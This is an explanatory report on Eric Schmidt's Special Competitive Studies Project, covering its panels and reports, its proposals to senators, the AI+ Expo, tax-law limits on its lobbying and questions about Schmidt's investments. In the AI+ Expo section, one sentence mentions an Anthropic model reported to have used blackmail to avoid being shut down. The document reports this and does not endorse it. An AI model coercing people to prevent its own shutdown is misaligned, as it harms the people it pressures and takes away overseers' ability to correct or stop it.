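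The form is a limited guide to Schmidt's interests. He wrote that he had "numerous investments" but gave no amounts, and he described the list of companies, which omits Innovation Endeavors, as incomplete. He answered "None" for himself and the project to the question about federal contracts and grants related to the hearing. That answer did not have to cover Rebellion's contracts, since the question concerns only the witness and the organization the witness represents. The questions about foreign money cover payments to organizations that pay the witness more than $10,000 a year, so they would not reveal the Hillhouse stake, which was an investment by a foundation that paid Schmidt nothing. The House requires the form only for testimony, so a private briefing for the same lawmakers would have left no such record.

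## What the project advises and how it reaches government

Six panels, each with its own staff and outside advisers, produce most of the project's advice. SCSP's *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022), for example, lists six staff members and four advisers for the economy panel, among them the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the former deputy national security advisor Matt Pottinger. Between October 2021 and August 2022 the project held 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts and officials. Its staff also had more than 400 other exchanges with people in business, universities, civil society and government.

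The staff turned this material into the project's first report, SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), released on 12 September 2022. In its launch announcement, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), SCSP stresses that this is not a consensus report. The commission's members had voted on their final report, but the experts the project consulted did not have to endorse this one. Their large number is therefore evidence that the project consulted widely, but it does not show that the experts broadly agreed.

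According to the report, the technology competition with China will decide by 2030 whether democracies or autocracies shape the world, and the United States had until 2025 to prepare. The report predicts that if China wins, it will capture most of the value of new technologies, other countries will depend on its digital networks, and it will annex Taiwan. SCSP's *The Panels* gives the aim of each panel, and SCSP's summary slides show which panels correspond to which chapters of the report.

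| Panel | Aim | A main proposal in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Future technology platforms | Lead in AI and other emerging technologies | A national process for choosing and funding key technologies |
| Economy | Keep the economy's competitive advantages | A "techno-industrial strategy" to fill gaps in important industries |
| Society | Keep democratic ideals resilient | AI rules sector by sector, mostly through existing agencies |
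| Foreign policy | Protect the competitiveness and values of the US and its allies | A technology alliance of democracies with its own bank |
| Defense | Keep a military-technical advantage | "Offset-X", a strategy of dispersed, networked forces and human-machine teams |
| Intelligence | Use AI to collect and analyze foreign intelligence | A national center for economic and technological intelligence |

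The foreign policy panel wanted wider powers for two federal bodies that finance exports and projects abroad. SCSP also urged Washington to build on the CHIPS and Science Act by investing in other strategic technologies. That $280 billion law, from August 2022, included $52 billion for semiconductors. The report's preface, signed by Schmidt and Bajraktari, leaves detailed resource recommendations to later action plans.

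### How Schmidt and Work explained the report

Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari took questions from reporters that morning. Schmidt called in from a plane after 36 hours in Ukraine, according to the transcript, the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022). He worried that Washington would now relax because "everybody assumes we passed the Chips Act and we're done". He also expected Beijing to respond to China's domestic troubles by investing even more in AI, chips and biology. He was also concerned about "platform wars". Huawei had gotten so far ahead in 5G that the United States had to ban its equipment, and a Chinese company owned TikTok, which he called the most popular app in America.

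Work said that American strategy had taken technological dominance for granted since World War II, and that twenty years in the Middle East had distracted the country while a rival caught up. Bajraktari added that only one budget cycle remained before 2025.

When a reporter asked what winning would look like, Work first said that if the United States lost, American companies would miss out on "trillions of dollars of future revenues" and China could run surveillance on a global scale. If the United States won, he said, it would control the world's digital infrastructure and dominate platforms such as 5G. By this reasoning, the success of American technology companies is part of national security, so almost anything that helps the industry can count as helping the country. That makes it hard to separate the project's advice from the interests of its donor, Schmidt, whose investments nobody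 mentioned at the briefing.

### One proposal, from panel to Senate

The platforms panel's main proposal is a useful example to trace because it reached senators in recognizable form. SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda*, the report's summary chapter, explains that the government had acted on chips, 5G and AI only after falling behind. To avoid this, the staff proposed a permanent process in which a network of experts would identify important technologies and judge how well rivals were placed in each. Each chosen technology would get an action plan with concrete goals, paid for with public and private money. The project had tried out the evaluation step over the previous year.

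The country had no central body to run such a process. The staff wanted a new body to coordinate agencies and companies, provide analysis and carry out the plans, but left open whether it should be in the executive branch, in Congress or in a public-private partnership.

In October 2023, Bajraktari made a more specific proposal to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings run by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. Bajraktari asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the Vice President, which would write a national technology strategy. A separate Office of Global Competition Analysis would study long-term trends and advise the council.

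The project's leaders had brought the basic plan with them from the commission, and the panel had worked out how such a council might choose technologies. More than a year after the report, senators had heard the plan, but Bajraktari was still asking for both bodies.

### Memos, testimony and former colleagues

The project also makes proposals outside its large reports. According to DefenseScoop, it sent the president and Congress a memo calling for a new unit to speed up the military's use of generative AI. In July 2026 it commented on draft rules for federal grants in its *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026). Such comments go into a public docket, where critics can read them before the government decides.

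Schmidt has testified to the House as the project's chair at least twice, before the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in May 2023 and the Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. The witness biography for the second hearing, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, covers his years at Google, his federal advisory posts and his philanthropy, but none of his current investments.

The project also has a less formal route into government through personal ties. In mid-2023 it held an event with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In FDD's transcript, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, Schmidt describes a recent State Department meeting on AI attended by Seth Center, an official who had worked with Schmidt's team. Schmidt said that people who leave a commission for government jobs become "your emissaries", and compared this to business, where a company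 is likely to buy from you if you can place your own person inside it. He was talking about former commission staff, but the project can use the same network.

### Summits and the AI+ Expo

The project also invites officials to its events. Four days after the first report came out, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave a keynote at its technology summit, as Boston Global Forum (2022) reported.

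The AI+ Expo, held in Washington every year since 2024, is much larger. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* advertises more than 18,000 registered attendees, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors, and prices booths for next year's event from $2,200 to $50,500. These figures come from the organizer's sales material, but the speaker list is impressive. SCSP's *Schedule at a Glance* for May 2026 lists the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the acting labor secretary and under secretaries from the commerce and energy departments. It also lists OpenAI's head of government sales and the chief executive of Google's public sector business.

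Government agencies also exhibit at the expo. The 2026 exhibitors included the defense and energy departments, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, according to George Washington University's events calendar. A year earlier, the Pentagon's research agency sent its small-business office, according to DARPA's *AI+ Expo* (2025). For a start-up without lobbyists, exhibiting is a cheap way to meet federal buyers. Large contractors get the same access, and the chair of the project that hosts the expo invests in AI companies.

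In *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune from the June 2025 Expo and an industry gala the same week. At the Expo, military leaders discussed Ukrainian drone attacks, and procurement experts discussed how the Pentagon could buy faster. Goldman heard nothing at either event about AI and copyright, or about a new Anthropic model that had used blackmail to avoid being shut down. One reporter cannot hear everything at an event of this size. The 2026 schedule did include a session by the Copyright Alliance, but it was a partner's side event, and companies and officials filled the main stages.

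### What tax law allows

The project is a company inside a private foundation, so it has to follow stricter lobbying rules than a public charity, which may do a limited amount of lobbying. Section 4945 of the tax code does not forbid private foundations to lobby, but it puts a 20% tax on any money they spend trying to influence legislation, and it also taxes managers who knowingly agree to the spending. The penalties rise steeply if the foundation does not correct the mistake.

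Two exceptions to the rule matter here. The first is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. A foundation's report may take a side and even support a particular bill, as long as it presents the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The foundation must not circulate the report only to people on one side, and the report must not directly urge readers to contact lawmakers. The second exception is for technical advice, including testimony, that a committee or other government body has requested in writing. A request from a single member of Congress is not enough.

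The rule also covers only legislation, so the project can comment on the grant rules or urge the Pentagon to reorganize without needing an exception. Schmidt can lobby as much as he likes as a private citizen with his own money.

The project has to be more careful when it asks for laws or spending. In the Senate statement, Bajraktari wrote that Congress "must appropriate" $32 billion for AI research. The technical-advice exception would cover this if the invitation met the written-request rule, and the research exception might cover it anyway. The commission, as a federal body, had been free to draft bills and hand them to Congress, which Schmidt called "pretty arrogant on our part". Bajraktari said at the 2023 event that congressional offices were still sending many requests about the commission's unpassed proposals. The project may answer them, but how it does so depends partly on who asks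 and whether they ask in writing. No one is publicly known to have accused it of breaking the rule.

These limits restrict how a foundation addresses lawmakers, but they do not require its advice to be disinterested, and the term "nonpartisan" in tax law does not concern the donor's investments.

### Whose interests the advice serves

After the 2022 report came out, the trade publication EE Times asked John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar at Santa Clara University, about Schmidt's apparent conflict of interest. In comments reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*, Pelissero said that people who advise the government should disclose any private interests "related to the recommendations that they are making". Disclosure would not require Schmidt to sell anything or stop giving advice, and the project could do it by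 listing relevant holdings in each report.

EPIC objected to the advice itself. In April 2022 Winters complained that a project blog post had attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". Winters also criticized the commission more broadly, which in EPIC's view praised privacy and accountability but proposed no specific protections for individuals.

The report that followed five months later was friendlier to regulation than those two phrases suggest. In it, the project called for data privacy rights, restrictions on particular uses of facial recognition, and ways for people to challenge unfair AI decisions. It also wanted to rely mainly on existing agencies and to regulate only the uses with the largest consequences. AI companies would probably prefer that approach to a new regulator with broad powers, but it is also common among people with no financial stake in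 AI.

Several other proposals would clearly help AI investors. They include more public money for technology and a military strategy that prioritizes software, which would suit a company like Rebellion Defense.

Some of the advice points the other way. The 2022 report criticizes weak controls on investment abroad, which it says leave Americans and their allies "funding and supporting the PRC's technology ambitions". That criticism is awkward for the Schmidt Fund, which has invested with the Chinese firm Hillhouse. Bajraktari told the Senate that a central authority could eventually regulate AI issues that cut across sectors, and asked for a public computing resource so that AI expertise would not end up in "a handful of companies". The project had published a memo on options for an AI regulator in June 2023, and it released a framework for identifying high-consequence uses of AI that November.

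At the 2022 briefing, Schmidt said of open-source AI that some inventions were "too dangerous to simply publish" and that there should be a conversation about slowing their distribution. Slowing distribution could reduce the risk of misuse, but it could also protect companies that keep their models closed. Advice can be sincere, sensible and profitable at once, so its content alone can't show whether the donor's interests shaped it.

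### Recent work and signs of adoption

Bajraktari was still in charge in the spring of 2026. He uses the title of president in *The Countdown is On* (Bajraktari, 2026), a newsletter sent two weeks before the Expo, and his biography on SCSP's website gives his title as "President & CEO".

Much of the project's recent work is narrower than the 2022 report. A series of assessments compares the United States and China one technology at a time. In June 2026 SCSP judged that the United States led in quantum technology overall, but that China was closing the gap and already had more "national leverage". SCSP also lists recent reports on electric vehicles, AI in espionage and the lessons of modern wars. Outside investors sometimes take part in the project's work. In November 2025 SCSP described a game about America's technological future that its staff had played with Lux Capital, a venture capital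 firm.

SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) updates the military strategy the project proposed in 2022. Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*, highlights the report's calls for a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps. Two staff members presented the report to defense reporters in a session transcribed by Defense Writers Group (2025).

Officials who agree with the project are much easier to find than laws that came from it. The best evidence of adoption concerns the commission that preceded it. Schmidt said in 2023 that about two-thirds of the legislation the commission's staff had drafted was now in the yearly defense acts. The people who did that work moved to the project, but they had done it for the commission.

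The four senators who ran the AI forums agreed with the request for $32 billion. Their May 2024 policy roadmap supported spending at least that much each year on non-defense AI, but they took the figure from the commission, and a roadmap does not appropriate money.

Sullivan used his 2022 keynote to explain a change in policy. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, he said, but in fields such as advanced chips it now needed as large a lead as possible. The commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chips, so the White House was going further than the commission had advised. Sullivan's choice of venue is a sign of the project's standing in Washington, but he could have settled the policy without its help.

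Many others in Washington were also arguing for a tougher technology policy toward China. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the project's May 2024 strategy report alongside *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner published a month later. It treats the report as a sign that fairly mainstream policy discussions were already moving in the essay's direction. If so, the project may be following opinion in Washington as much as leading it.

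When he discussed the technology alliance of democracies at the 2022 briefing, Work said the commission had made a very similar proposal. The State Department received it well, he said, and immediately began talks with European allies. But eighteen months after the commission's final report, he still called the alliance "more of an aspirational goal".
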